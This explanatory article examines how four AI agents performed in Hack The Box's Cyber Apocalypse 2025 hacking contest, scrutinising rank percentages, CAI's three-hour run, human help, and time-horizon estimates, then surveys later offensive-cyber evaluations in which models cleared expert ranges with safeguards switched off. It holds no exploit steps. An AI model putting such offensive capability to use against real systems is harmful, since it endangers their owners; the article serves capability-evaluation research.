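# AI agents in Hack The Box's Cyber Apocalypse 2025 hacking competition

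## The competition and the AI agents that entered it

In March 2025 four AI agents competed in Cyber Apocalypse, a five-day online hacking competition with 8,129 registered teams. The best of them, a Spanish system called CAI, solved 20 of the 62 challenges and finished 859th.

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, that works through a task in many steps. The agents' scores in this competition date from early 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then. Eight months later, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) reported in *GPT-5 at CTFs* that OpenAI's GPT-5 had outperformed 90–95% of competitors in live contests against top international teams.

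Hack The Box, a company that runs online hacking exercises and competitions, organises Cyber Apocalypse every year. Palisade Research, which studies what attackers could do with AI systems, set up a track for AI agents at the 2025 edition. The agents appeared on the same scoreboard as the other entrants.

### How a capture-the-flag contest works

Cyber Apocalypse is a capture-the-flag (CTF) competition. Teams solve security puzzles called challenges, each hiding one or more secret strings of characters called flags. A team might find a flag by breaking a cipher or getting into a badly protected website, and it earns points by entering the flag in a form. Having the flag proves that the team solved the puzzle, so no judge has to read a solution, and scoring works the same way for people and programs.

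Hack The Box used the "jeopardy" format, in which challenges are independent and sorted by category, and teams solve them in any order. In the main alternative, attack and defence, teams protect their own systems while breaking into each other's. *InterCode* (2023), a paper on testing language models in interactive coding, describes solving such challenges as a process of trial and error, in which the solver explores, debugs, tries something and looks at the result. Humans and agents usually need more than one attempt, so a chatbot that answers only once would fail most challenges.

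Teams can solve some challenges using only the files they download. *EncryptedScroll*, a walkthrough by the player shibudocs, describes one from 2025. The challenge is a single small program that displays an "Ancient Elven Scroll" and prompts the player for a mage's spell. The correct spell is the flag, and the player can work it out from the program file.

A remote challenge requires interaction with an external machine. *Whispers of the Moonbeam* (mH4ck3r0n3, 2025) describes one that had no files, only the website of a fantasy tavern with a page where visitors type commands. The flag was on the website's server, so a player could reach it only by sending input to the site and studying the replies. Remote challenges can be easy. mH4ck3r0n3 rated this one 1 out of 10 for difficulty and recorded taking two minutes to get the flag.

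A person with a web browser barely notices whether a challenge is local or remote. For an agent, how much the difference matters depends on its harness, the software that gives the model tools, instructions and a working loop. If the harness can't exchange data well with another machine, the agent may be unable to solve even a two-minute remote challenge, however capable the model. Petrov and Volkov (2025) reported for Palisade, in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, that about two thirds of the 2025 challenges were remote.

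### The 2025 edition

The contest ran from 21 March at 13:00 UTC to 26 March. It closed at 21:00 according to Hack The Box's *Cyber Apocalypse 2025* event page, but at 12:59 according to CTFtime, a site that lists hacking competitions. Entry was free, teams could have up to 20 players, and the difficulty ranged from beginner to advanced. The contest had a story, "Tales from Eldoria", about players trapped in an online fantasy game after an AI program called Helios takes over its servers.

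Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *CAI*, the paper in which CAI's makers present their system, give the size of the event as 18,369 players and 62 challenges, with 77 flags in 11 categories. Hack The Box advertised seven categories beforehand, and a player's account, syking-xyz's *Cyber Apocalypse 2025 CTF* (2025), lists ten. Put together, the two lists come to eleven:

- web
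- cryptography
- reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code)
- "pwn" (taking control of a running program through its bugs)
- forensics
- hardware
- blockchain
- secure coding
- competitive programming
- AI
- open-source intelligence (finding facts in public sources)

Teams could have up to 20 players, but the average team had just over two. Only 3,994 of the 8,129 registered teams were active, meaning that they solved at least one challenge. Entry was free, and many people evidently signed up and then did little or nothing. The top teams are much stronger. At the 2024 edition, eight teams solved all 67 challenges, according to panawesome (2024) in *Cyber Apocalypse 2024 event recap*.

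Hack The Box valued the prizes at more than $95,000, but little of that was cash. The winning team's package, worth over $30,000, included $2,674 in cash, and the rest was mostly subscriptions to the company's own training. Only the top ten teams won substantial prizes, apart from some prize draws and an award for the best write-up.

The company also published seven rules, none of which forbade AI. Most ban cheating and vandalism, such as attacking the contest's own systems or other teams, guessing flags by brute force, and trading flags or hints. Another forbids overloading a challenge, for instance with automated tools that run many threads. Human teams were therefore as free to use AI as Palisade was, and some of the "human" results may include help from a chatbot.

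Hack The Box has since become stricter about automation. In its rules for a 2026 event, it warned that teams could lose their prizes for obvious over-automated solving and that it might interview teams about how they reached their solutions. By then, agents were common among strong players. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reported that 17 of the top 25 teams at one of the company's 2026 contests used them.

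### Why Palisade wanted AI entrants

Palisade was interested in how to measure AI capabilities. Policymakers and AI companies want to know whether a model could do serious damage for a motivated attacker, and safety organisations typically try to find out by running their own tests. These tests measure the model together with its harness and instructions, so a low score can mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for getting the best performance a model can give on a task.

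Petrov and Volkov give two cases in which testers seem to have missed much of what AI could do. Meta originally reported success rates of 5% on buffer overflows and 24% on advanced memory corruption in CyberSecEval 2, a test suite from 2024. Both kinds of attack exploit errors in how a program handles memory. Google's security researchers at Project Zero then reached 100% and 76% in their Project Naptime, with what Petrov and Volkov call straightforward changes to the agent.

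Their other case is InterCode-CTF, a set of capture-the-flag tasks that Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) places at high-school level. The success rate rose from 40% to 92% after Palisade's own researchers spent five weeks on elicitation. Petrov and Volkov name GPT-4o as the model behind both figures, but the paper they cite for the 40% dates from 2023, and OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. If the lower figure came from an older model, better elicitation explains only part of the increase.

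Palisade concluded that the field should not rely on any single team to test a model, because each team makes its own assumptions about how to set the model up, and any mistakes in them would affect the estimate of what the model can do. It proposed offering a prize, letting many outside teams build the best agent they can, and judging the technology by the best result. Organisers already run hundreds of capture-the-flag (CTF) contests a year, and adding AI entrants takes modest prize money and some coordination.

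In a contest, unlike in most benchmarks, large numbers of people also attempt the same challenges. Petrov and Volkov argue that a comparison with human teams is more useful to policymakers than a percentage score on a test. That seems right, provided one knows who the human teams were and how hard they tried. Using a contest to measure what a model can do also depends on turnout, because the best result out of fifty competing teams would be much stronger evidence than the best out of two.

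### Four agents from two teams

Palisade recruited two AI entrants for Cyber Apocalypse. It invited the AI teams from a smaller contest between AI and human teams that it had run with Hack The Box a week earlier. For the earlier contest, Palisade had approached nine startups that build AI for security testing. None accepted, and most did not reply. Petrov and Volkov suspect that such companies either serve particular customers and do not need a public ranking, or earn their reputation in bug bounty programmes, where firms pay outsiders for reporting flaws.

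The one startup that did take part, Alias Robotics, had volunteered without being invited. It also entered CAI in Cyber Apocalypse. The other outside teams did not enter, including one that Palisade had recruited from a frontier AI lab. The only other team to enter was Palisade itself, with three agents, so Cyber Apocalypse tested crowdsourcing with just one outside company.

Money may have been part of the reason. The earlier contest had a $7,500 prize pool, and Petrov and Volkov give the same sum as the total for both events, which leaves nothing for an AI prize at Cyber Apocalypse. CAI's makers report winning $750 the week before but mention no winnings from Cyber Apocalypse. The AI teams could very likely compete only for the ordinary prizes, which required a top-ten finish.

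CAI, short for Cybersecurity AI, was by far the most elaborate entry. Petrov and Volkov estimate that its harness took about 500 developer hours, roughly three months of full-time work for one person. CAI is an open-source framework for building agents rather than one fixed agent. Each agent pairs a language model with tools for running commands, searching the web, handling code and connecting to other machines. The model reasons about the challenge and issues a command, and the harness returns the output. This repeats until the agent finds nothing more to do or a person steps in. An agent can also hand a task to another with a different speciality, and the framework comes with ready-made arrangements, such as a "red team" agent for attack and a "blue team" agent for defence.

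CAI is designed so that a human operator can interrupt it at any time with a keystroke and steer it, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues consider fully autonomous systems premature. When they tested CAI on Hack The Box's regular exercises, one researcher supervised many of the runs at once, and some challenges required human feedback. They describe the setup for the contest held the week before Cyber Apocalypse as mostly autonomous, with minimal supervision. They don't describe how much supervision CAI had during Cyber Apocalypse, so it is unclear whether a human gave it hints on any of the 20 challenges it solved.

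Palisade's agents took much less work to build. One was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which Palisade used off the shelf with a prompt for solving CTF challenges. Claude Code reads and edits files and runs commands in a terminal, which is much of what a player does with a downloaded challenge.

React&Plan came out of Palisade's earlier research. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), Rustem Turtayev and colleagues tried it and simpler designs on InterCode-CTF. React&Plan adds an explicit planning step to ReAct, a common design in which the model repeatedly writes down a thought, takes an action and looks at the result.

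The last agent, Aider, is an open-source assistant for editing code from the command line. Petrov and Volkov do not explain how Palisade adapted it, but they thank a colleague, Alexander Bondarenko, for "experimenting with the Aider agent", which suggests a trial more than a serious entry. Palisade had not designed its harness to interact with external machines, and most of the contest's challenges were remote.

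Petrov and Volkov also do not name the models behind any of the four agents. Claude Code normally runs on Anthropic's Claude models, so it probably used one of those, but the version is unknown. The best guess for CAI is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. CAI's makers had compared seven models on 23 challenges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19 and the runner-up, OpenAI's o3-mini, solved 14, so they chose Claude 3.7 Sonnet for their week of tests on Hack The Box's regular exercises. They do not state that they used it in the competition.

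In December 2025, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, credited the company's own model, alias1, with CAI's success at five contests that year, including Cyber Apocalypse. But alias1 was not one of the seven models in the earlier comparison, and the December setup uses Claude Opus 4.5 for support, which Anthropic released only in November. That description fits a later version of CAI than the one that competed in March. Without the model names, nobody can tell how much of CAI's lead over Palisade's agents came from 500 hours of work on the harness and how much came from the model inside it.

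## Where the agents placed and how their makers explain it

CAI was the only one of the four AI agents to finish in the top half of the active teams. The table shows the final standings that Petrov and Volkov reported, with each rank as a percentage of the 8,129 registered teams and of the 3,994 active ones. A lower percentage is better.

| Agent | Challenges solved (of 62) | Final rank | Share of registered teams | Share of active teams |
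|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | 20 | 859 | 10.6% | 21.5% |
| Palisade Claude Code | 5 | 2,496 | 30.7% | 62.5% |
| Palisade Aider | 3 | 2,953 | 36.3% | 73.9% |
| Palisade React&Plan | 2 | 3,199 | 39.4% | 80.1% |

Agents have since gone far beyond these March 2025 scores. Kovacs (December 2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks.

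### What "top 10%" means

Petrov and Volkov describe CAI's result as top 10% of all registered teams and top 21% of active teams. They rounded both figures down in CAI's favour, from 10.6% and just over 21.5%, but this matters much less than the choice between registered and active teams, which doubles the percentage.

Of the 8,129 registered teams, 4,135 solved nothing, so any team that solved at least one challenge finished in the top half. React&Plan solved 2 of the 62 challenges and finished ahead of 4,930 teams (61% of the field), only 795 of which had solved anything. CAI finished ahead of 7,270 teams, 57% of which had solved nothing.

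The 4,135 teams that solved nothing should count in CAI's ranking if they tried hard and failed, but not if they signed up and never opened a challenge. The published totals don't separate the two groups. But at least one challenge took an experienced player two minutes, so a team that made a serious attempt would probably have solved something. The figure for active teams is therefore likely to be more accurate, though it slightly understates the agents' performance.

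Many of the active teams were casual too. Hack The Box offered a certificate of attendance to anyone with more than 200 points, and CAI's flags were worth about 640 points each on average, so one flag could be enough. CTFtime lists a team that came 1,796th with 8,900 points, which put it above the median active team with less than half of CAI's 19,275 points. CAI clearly did better than a typical team that tried the contest and solved a few challenges. Its rank alone can't show how it compares with professional hackers, because the scoreboard doesn't record who the players were.

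The share of registered teams that solve no challenges also varies between contests, which makes percentile rankings hard to compare. Anthropic entered its model Claude in seven competitions in 2025, including picoCTF, a contest aimed at high-school students. At picoCTF, 62% of registered teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 49% at Cyber Apocalypse. An agent that beat half of these active teams would be in the top 31% of registered teams at picoCTF and the top 25% at Cyber Apocalypse.

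The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* gave both percentages, but it also repeated Palisade's statement that the best AI had beaten about 90% of human teams. The figure is 78% among active teams. The headline fits Cyber Apocalypse badly, since three of the four agents finished below the median active team. Petrov and Volkov write in their conclusion that the best AI "outperforms 90% humans", although the scoreboard ranked teams, not individuals.

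A team of four students from IIIT Kottayam, an Indian technical institute, came 487th with 27,100 points, 7,825 more than CAI. The team had formed only in January 2025. One member, syking-xyz, solved four of the five competitive programming challenges and two beginner-level web challenges, but failed at every open-source intelligence challenge and gave up on a blockchain one for lack of any experience. The students beat the best AI entrant despite clear gaps in their knowledge, but they had five days, while CAI ran for three hours.

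Such a comparison would be harder to make today. In *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), a player who had competed with leading teams argues that frontier AI has broken the open format and that scoreboards no longer measure human skill cleanly.

### CAI's three-hour run

CAI's makers at Alias Robotics attribute its final rank to their switching it off after three hours. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that CAI was 22nd at that point, with 30 of the 77 flags and 19,275 points, and that it fell to 859th as other teams kept playing. They don't say why they stopped it.

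CAI's 30 flags and the 20 challenges in the final standings describe the same result, because some challenges contained several flags. The company counts flags, which gives CAI a higher percentage (39%) than counting challenges does (32%).

The scores of human teams support the claim that CAI gained nothing after the third hour. CTFtime lists one team in 795th place with 20,375 points and another in 1,067th with 16,475. A straight line between the two gives about 19,450 points for 859th place, close to the 19,275 that CAI had when it stopped. The claim that CAI was 22nd at that moment comes only from the company, and there is no similar check on it.

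If the account is right, CAI played for three hours of a contest that lasted about 120 by CTFtime's dates, yet only 858 teams finished with a higher score. More time could only have added flags, so its final rank of 859th understates how good it was. The result is also impressive as evidence of speed.

The early rank, by contrast, favors the agents. The contest opened on a Friday at 13:00 UTC, which was early afternoon in central Europe and six in the morning in California. Many players would have been at work, at school or asleep, while an agent can start as soon as the challenges appear. An agent can also work on many challenges at once. CAI ran as several instances, while the average human team had just over two people.

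Human teams probably did most of their solving later. Help Net Security reported that in another Hack The Box contest, the median solve in 2024 came 26 hours after the start. If Cyber Apocalypse was similar, the scoreboard at three hours showed only a small part of what the human teams would eventually solve. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues nevertheless write in a December 2025 paper that CAI "outperformed 99.7% of teams at peak". That percentage is based on all 8,129 teams, including those that had not started and the half that never solved anything.

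### Would CAI have kept its pace?

The contest results don't show how CAI would have done with more time. Its early rate of ten flags an hour can't simply be extended, because solvers tend to get the easy challenges first and then slow down. At that rate, CAI would have captured the other 47 flags in under five hours and completed the contest on the first evening.

CAI would have needed far more points to stay near 22nd place. CTFtime lists a team that finished 112th with 49,175 points, about two and a half times CAI's total. Even to match the students in 487th place, CAI would have needed about twelve more flags, assuming they were worth as much on average as the ones it had.

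Other contests from 2025 suggest that agents of that period slowed sharply after a fast start. In June, Claude entered Airbnb's invitation-only competition for technology companies. Anthropic reports that Claude solved 13 of the 30 challenges in the first hour, which put it in fourth place. It solved two more over the next two days and finished 39th out of about 180 teams.

CAI's own record is similar. In November 2025 it joined a long-running contest called Pointer Overflow and, according to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, solved 44 challenges in its first eight and a half hours. It ran for about 24 hours in total, on and off over 60 hours, and ended with 58 solves. Its rate fell from about five solves an hour to about one, with 27% of the challenges still unsolved. They still project that CAI would have reached the maximum score in about 80 hours. Their own numbers don't support that, because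 the remaining challenges were presumably the hardest for it.

After that contest the company changed CAI so that it could run for longer, recover better from errors and keep its progress between sessions. The new version ran for 43 hours at Neurogrid, a contest among AI teams later that month, and won. It earned more than 60% of its points in the first six hours but was still scoring late in the run. The version that played in March lacked these improvements. With five full days it would very likely have finished above 859th place, but there is no good reason to think it could have stayed near 22nd.

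Alias Robotics also has a product to sell, so its account calls for some caution. The company offers its alias1 model by subscription, and the December paper spends several pages on how much less it costs to run than a rival model. The paper groups Cyber Apocalypse with four other contests under the heading "Five CTF Dominations", although CAI placed 859th. It also gives the time available as 72 hours, when the contest lasted about 120. That mistake doesn't help CAI, since it makes three hours look like a larger part of the contest, but it suggests that nobody checked the details carefully.

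### How much human help CAI had

In the company's December paper, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues don't specify how much supervision CAI had at Cyber Apocalypse. They write only that CAI can get through entire competitions automatically, "with humans teleoperating", which could mean anything from restarting a stuck run to suggesting which attack to try.

The difference matters because Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues themselves report that human judgement at the right moments significantly raised CAI's success rate in their tests, particularly on complex cryptography and reverse engineering. The pace at Cyber Apocalypse, 30 flags in three hours or an average of one every six minutes, left little time for heavy guidance. But Petrov and Volkov list seven people in the CAI team, and a few well-timed hints would not have taken long. The 20 challenges are best treated as the result of CAI plus an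 unknown amount of human help.

### Palisade's agents and the remote challenges

Palisade's three agents solved between two and five challenges each. Petrov and Volkov blame the harness, which Palisade had not designed for the remote challenges that made up about two thirds of the contest.

This explains only part of the result. The agents could have solved the remaining third, about 21 of the 62 challenges, from downloaded files. Claude Code, the best of the three, solved five challenges in all. Even if all five were among these 21, it failed on about 16 others where the harness was not an obstacle. Aider solved at most three of the 21, and React&Plan at most two.

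If a better connection had let Claude Code solve remote challenges at the same rate as local ones, about 24%, it would have solved around 15 of the 62 challenges, against CAI's 20. That would explain about ten of the fifteen challenges that separated the two agents, leaving five to some other cause. The real split could be quite different, since remote challenges may have been harder or easier than local ones.

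The "something else" may have been CAI's more elaborate harness or a better model, but it is hard to tell. Petrov and Volkov also do not report how long Palisade ran its agents or how many challenges each one attempted. An agent that ran for an afternoon could get the same score as one that worked for five days without making progress.

CAI faced the same mix of challenges, and its harness included tools for connecting to other machines. It almost certainly solved some remote challenges, because getting all 20 of its solves from local ones would have meant solving nearly every local challenge in the contest, including the hardest.

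Anthropic's experience makes it plausible that the harness hurt Palisade's results a lot. At picoCTF, Claude made its slowest progress while a researcher copied challenges into a chat window by hand, and did far better once it had access to Kali Linux, an operating system with security tools built in. In a separate network-defence competition, Anthropic's researchers accidentally gave Claude an outdated version of the tool it used to run commands, and Claude performed worse.

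Palisade had warned that a test run by a single team can underestimate AI, and its own entries illustrate this. Its best entry solved 5 challenges and placed 2,496th, while an outside AI team solved four times as many in three hours.

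## What human solving times say about the agents' ability

An agent's rank depends on who else enters the contest. Petrov and Volkov also measured the agents against the difficulty of the challenges, judged by how long human teams needed to solve each one. They estimated that AI could solve about half of the challenges that take people around an hour. That rough figure is plausible for March 2025, but the best models of 2026 do far better.

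### From solving times to a time horizon

The method comes from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time humans take to solve tasks that an AI has an estimated 50% chance of solving. They paid professionals to complete software tasks, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

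Applied to a hacking contest, the calculation has four steps:

1. Take the human time for each challenge. Hack The Box already measures this to rate difficulty. Its clock starts when a participant first downloads the files or starts the challenge's machine, and stops when the participant submits the correct flag. The median of these times represents the challenge.
2. Mark whether AI solved the challenge.
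3. Fit a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. Read off the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

Using the logarithm means that going from 5 to 10 minutes counts as the same step as going from 5 to 10 hours. The curve has this formula:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-b(\log_2 h - \log_2 t))}$$

Here P is the chance that the AI solves a challenge, t is the human time, h is the horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as challenges get longer. Fitting the model finds the h and b that best match the actual successes and failures. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and P is one half.

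Suppose the horizon is 78 minutes and the slope b is 0.6, which is an illustrative value, not Palisade's. The formula then gives the AI a 76% chance of solving a challenge that takes people 20 minutes and a 24% chance of solving one that takes them five hours. The AI has an 80% chance on a challenge that takes people about 16 minutes.

As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a horizon of about an hour measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

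An agent may solve some tasks near its 50% time horizon every time and others never. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on software tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A contest can't show which tasks fall into which group, because each agent enters only once.

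The method also needs a good number of failures, so Palisade couldn't use its smaller contest from the week before, where the best agents had solved nearly everything.

### Palisade's one-hour estimate

At Cyber Apocalypse, the estimated horizon is about 1.3 hours when the human times come from the top 1% of teams. Petrov and Volkov round this to about an hour. They repeated the calculation with other cut-offs for who counts as an expert and got estimates of a similar order of magnitude, though an estimate could double or halve and still fit that description.

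Petrov and Volkov write in their abstract that agents can "reliably" solve challenges that take a median participant an hour or less, but this is based on a 50% chance of success, which most people wouldn't call reliable. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons, the human solving times at which they succeed 80% of the time, were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. If the same ratio held for hacking, the agents would have reached 80% only on challenges that take people no more than 13 to 20 minutes.

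The phrase "median participant" is also a problem, because the main estimate uses the top 1% of teams. Petrov and Volkov may mean the median time within the group they chose, but the top 1% is only about 80 teams, and the median registered team solved nothing. A challenge that takes a top team an hour would probably take an average player longer, so the phrase understates the agents' ability, although "reliably" overstates it.

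Including weaker teams may not raise the estimate much, because a team has a solving time only for the challenges it solved. The times for the hardest challenges therefore come mostly from strong teams, whatever the cut-off.

### Problems with the human times

Leaving out failed attempts makes challenges look quicker to solve than they are. If ten teams try a challenge and only the two fastest solve it, the recorded time reflects only those two. Kwa and colleagues, whose paid professionals failed more than half the time on many of the longer tasks, had the same problem and note that it leads to underestimates of AI performance. The effect should be smaller among the top 1% of contest teams, who solved more of the challenges.

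Breaks have the opposite effect. They make challenges look longer, which raises the estimated horizon. Kwa and colleagues recorded their professionals' screens and paid bonuses for speed, but contest players could open a challenge on Friday evening and submit the flag on Saturday, and the time between first access and flag would include the night. Looking at several challenges at once before settling on one would also lengthen the recorded time.

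Teamwork and chatbots, on the other hand, could have shortened the human times. Several members of a team could share a challenge, and Hack The Box's rules did not forbid AI. METR discarded attempts in which people used AI tools it had disallowed. It is hard to say which of these errors is largest, so the human times could be too long or too short.

Solving times also depend heavily on who is being timed. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the maintainers of METR's own software to fix the same problems. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. An experienced contest player who has seen a type of puzzle many times may have a similar advantage over a capable programmer who hasn't.

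### Problems with the AI results

CAI's makers report switching it off after three hours, so it may never have tried some of the 42 challenges it didn't solve. If Palisade treated all unsolved challenges alike, it counted these as failures. If CAI had never opened 22 of the 42, for example, it would have solved 20 of the 40 challenges it tried. Its success rate would then be 50% rather than 32%, and its estimated horizon would be longer. The difference would be small if CAI skipped mainly the hardest challenges, since it would probably have failed those anyway. Any human hints to CAI would have raised the estimate.

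Petrov and Volkov also don't state which agents the curve covers, whereas Kwa and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each agent. Palisade might have used CAI alone, credited AI with any challenge that at least one agent solved, or averaged the results of all four agents. An average would include the failures of Palisade's own agents, which had trouble with remote challenges.

The scores make averaging unlikely. Together, the four agents achieved 30 of a possible 248 solves, or 12%. With a horizon of 1.3 hours and the illustrative slope of 0.6, the formula gives a 12% chance of solving challenges that take people about 13 hours. It is hard to believe that a typical challenge took the top teams that long, since they had five days for 62 of them. CAI's own success rate of 32% corresponds to about three hours, which is more plausible.

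Palisade's agents solved at most ten challenges that CAI didn't, so the two remaining options would give fairly similar results. The one-hour figure is therefore probably an estimate for CAI, perhaps with a small contribution from the other agents. It doesn't describe AI agents in general, and certainly not the three that solved five or fewer challenges.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) recalculated METR's horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. If hacking challenges behave the same way, Palisade's 50% estimate would be more reliable than any 80% figure derived from it, because the 80% figure falls within that range.

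### Other studies of hacking tasks

Several groups have since measured time horizons for offensive cybersecurity, meaning attacks as opposed to defence. Sean Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, tested models on five existing or home-made sets of tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a 2026 study by Lyptus Research. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described its own measurements in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

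| Source | AI measured | Human times | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov and Volkov | Agents at Cyber Apocalypse, March 2025 | Top 1% of contest teams | About 1.3 hours at 50% |
| Peters | Best models of mid-2025 | Mostly AI-assisted estimates, plus some fastest solves | 6 minutes at 50% |
| AISI | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Timed experts for over a third of tasks, expert estimates for the rest | 16 minutes at 80% |
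| The Decoder on Lyptus Research | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | Human experts | About 3 hours at 50% |

Peters's figure is 13 times lower than Palisade's, even though the models were newer. The difference is probably due mainly to the human solving times. The only measured times Peters had were "first blood" times, which record how long the first team in a competition took to solve a challenge. Peters used these to help estimate the times for other challenges, and suggests that they explain much of the low result. A challenge that the fastest team solves in six minutes could take a good team far longer.

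The models in that study also had less support. Peters gave each one a single attempt per task, which *extending cyber task horizons* (2025) lists among the study's clear limitations, and at most 25 actions on the harder challenges. CAI's makers, by contrast, had spent about 500 hours on its harness. Many of the tasks had probably been in the models' training data, but that would have raised the study's result, so it can't explain the gap.

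Lyptus's study provides a rough check on Palisade's number. It found that the horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex came out in February 2026, eleven months after Cyber Apocalypse. Halving their three-hour horizons every 5.7 months gives about 50 minutes for March 2025. The trend line would give somewhat less, since both models were above it, according to Jack Clark's *Import AI 452*. The two estimates agree fairly well, given how differently the two groups measured human times.

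The three-hour figure depended heavily on how much computing the model could use. Lyptus gave each model two million tokens per task (tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes). When the researchers re-ran the tasks GPT-5.3 Codex had failed with ten million tokens, its horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to the summary *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. Some of that increase may have come from having another try.

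### How far AI has moved past the 2025 figure

AISI estimated in February 2026 that the 80% horizon for its hacking tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends by a wide margin.

AISI had six tasks that take experts eight to 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth after AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens. A comparison with Palisade's 1.3 hours is only approximate, because the tasks and experts were different. But in little more than a year, models had gone from solving about half of the one-hour challenges to solving nearly all of the eight-hour ones.

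A horizon estimate needs tasks that the model fails, and by then these were running out. AISI couldn't calculate a horizon without the token limit. METR warns on its page that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

AISI has therefore turned to cyber ranges, which take many steps to break through. It estimates that one of these, "The Last Ones", would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the hardest range has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. In late 2026, two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards switched off.

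Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median time as 15.4 hours. That is how long the model ran, whereas a time horizon measures how long a person would need, so the figure can't be compared with Palisade's 1.3-hour time horizon.

RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes tests in which people tried hard capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges with the help of chatbots from August 2025. Both novices and technically skilled participants found the challenges very difficult, even with eight hours. By 2026, people with no cybersecurity expertise could solve all of them using AI agents.

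## How the results differed from the smaller AI-versus-human contest

A week before Cyber Apocalypse, CAI solved 19 of 20 challenges in a smaller contest called AI vs. Humans. Its success rate dropped from 95% to 32% in Cyber Apocalypse, largely because that contest was harder for everyone and CAI spent only three hours on it. Palisade's agents fell much further behind the human teams. These scores date from March 2025. A year later, agents could solve almost every challenge in contests of easy to medium difficulty.

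### The AI vs. Humans contest

Palisade and Hack The Box ran AI vs. Humans for 48 hours, from 14 to 16 March 2025, with a prize pool of $7,500. The contest had 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering, and CTFtime lists their difficulty as "Very Easy to Medium".

Palisade wanted to make it as easy as possible for AI teams to compete, so it used challenges that agents could solve from downloaded files. It tested its own React&Plan agent on older challenges in Hack The Box's style to set a difficulty at which AI would solve about half. The contest turned out to be easier than intended. React&Plan solved 14 of the 20 challenges, and four of the seven agents that Petrov and Volkov list solved 19.

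Of the 403 registered teams, 158 were active, including six AI teams (Palisade ran two agents). CAI came 20th, Palisade's Claude Code 21st, an agent called FCT 30th and one called imperturbable 33rd. All four solved 19 challenges, so speed decided their order.

CAI took about 500 hours of work, while imperturbable's developer spent 17 hours adapting existing agents, partly on prompts that stopped the model from guessing flags. Only one challenge was left to solve, so the contest couldn't show whether the extra work had made CAI better.

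No agent solved that last challenge. Hack The Box guessed that the challenge required inspecting a program while it ran, or that heavily scrambled code had defeated the agents. But Anthropic reports that the challenge also had the lowest success rate among human teams, about 14%, so it may simply have been the hardest.

The published accounts differ on some numbers. Hack The Box counts eight AI teams, five of them with 19 solves. Anthropic reports that its model Claude came 30th overall and fourth of eight AI teams. This matches FCT's overall rank and score, but FCT is third among the agents in Palisade's table. The accounts are consistent if the table omits one AI team that solved 19 challenges and finished between 22nd and 29th.

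The order among the AI teams meant little. Anthropic started Claude 32 minutes late because the researcher in charge was moving into a new apartment. Anthropic calculates that Claude would have been the top AI team if it had started on time.

### Why CAI's score fell more than its rank

The table compares the two contests, with results for the three agents that entered both.

| | AI vs. Humans | Cyber Apocalypse |
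|---|---|---|
| Length | 48 hours | About 120 hours |
| Challenges | 20 | 62 |
| Categories | 2 | 11 |
| Remote challenges | None | About two thirds |
| Registered teams | 403 | 8,129 |
| Active teams | 158 | 3,994 |
| CAI: challenges solved | 19 (95%) | 20 (32%) |
| CAI: rank among registered teams | Top 5% | Top 11% |
| CAI: rank among active teams | Top 13% | Top 22% |
| Claude Code: challenges solved | 19 (95%) | 5 (8%) |
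| Claude Code: rank among active teams | Top 13% | Top 62% |
| React&Plan: challenges solved | 14 (70%) | 2 (3%) |
| React&Plan: rank among active teams | Top 42% | Top 80% |

From the smaller contest to Cyber Apocalypse, CAI's success rate fell by two thirds, but its rank fell only from the top 5% of registered teams to the top 11%. Harder challenges can lower every team's score without changing how the teams rank.

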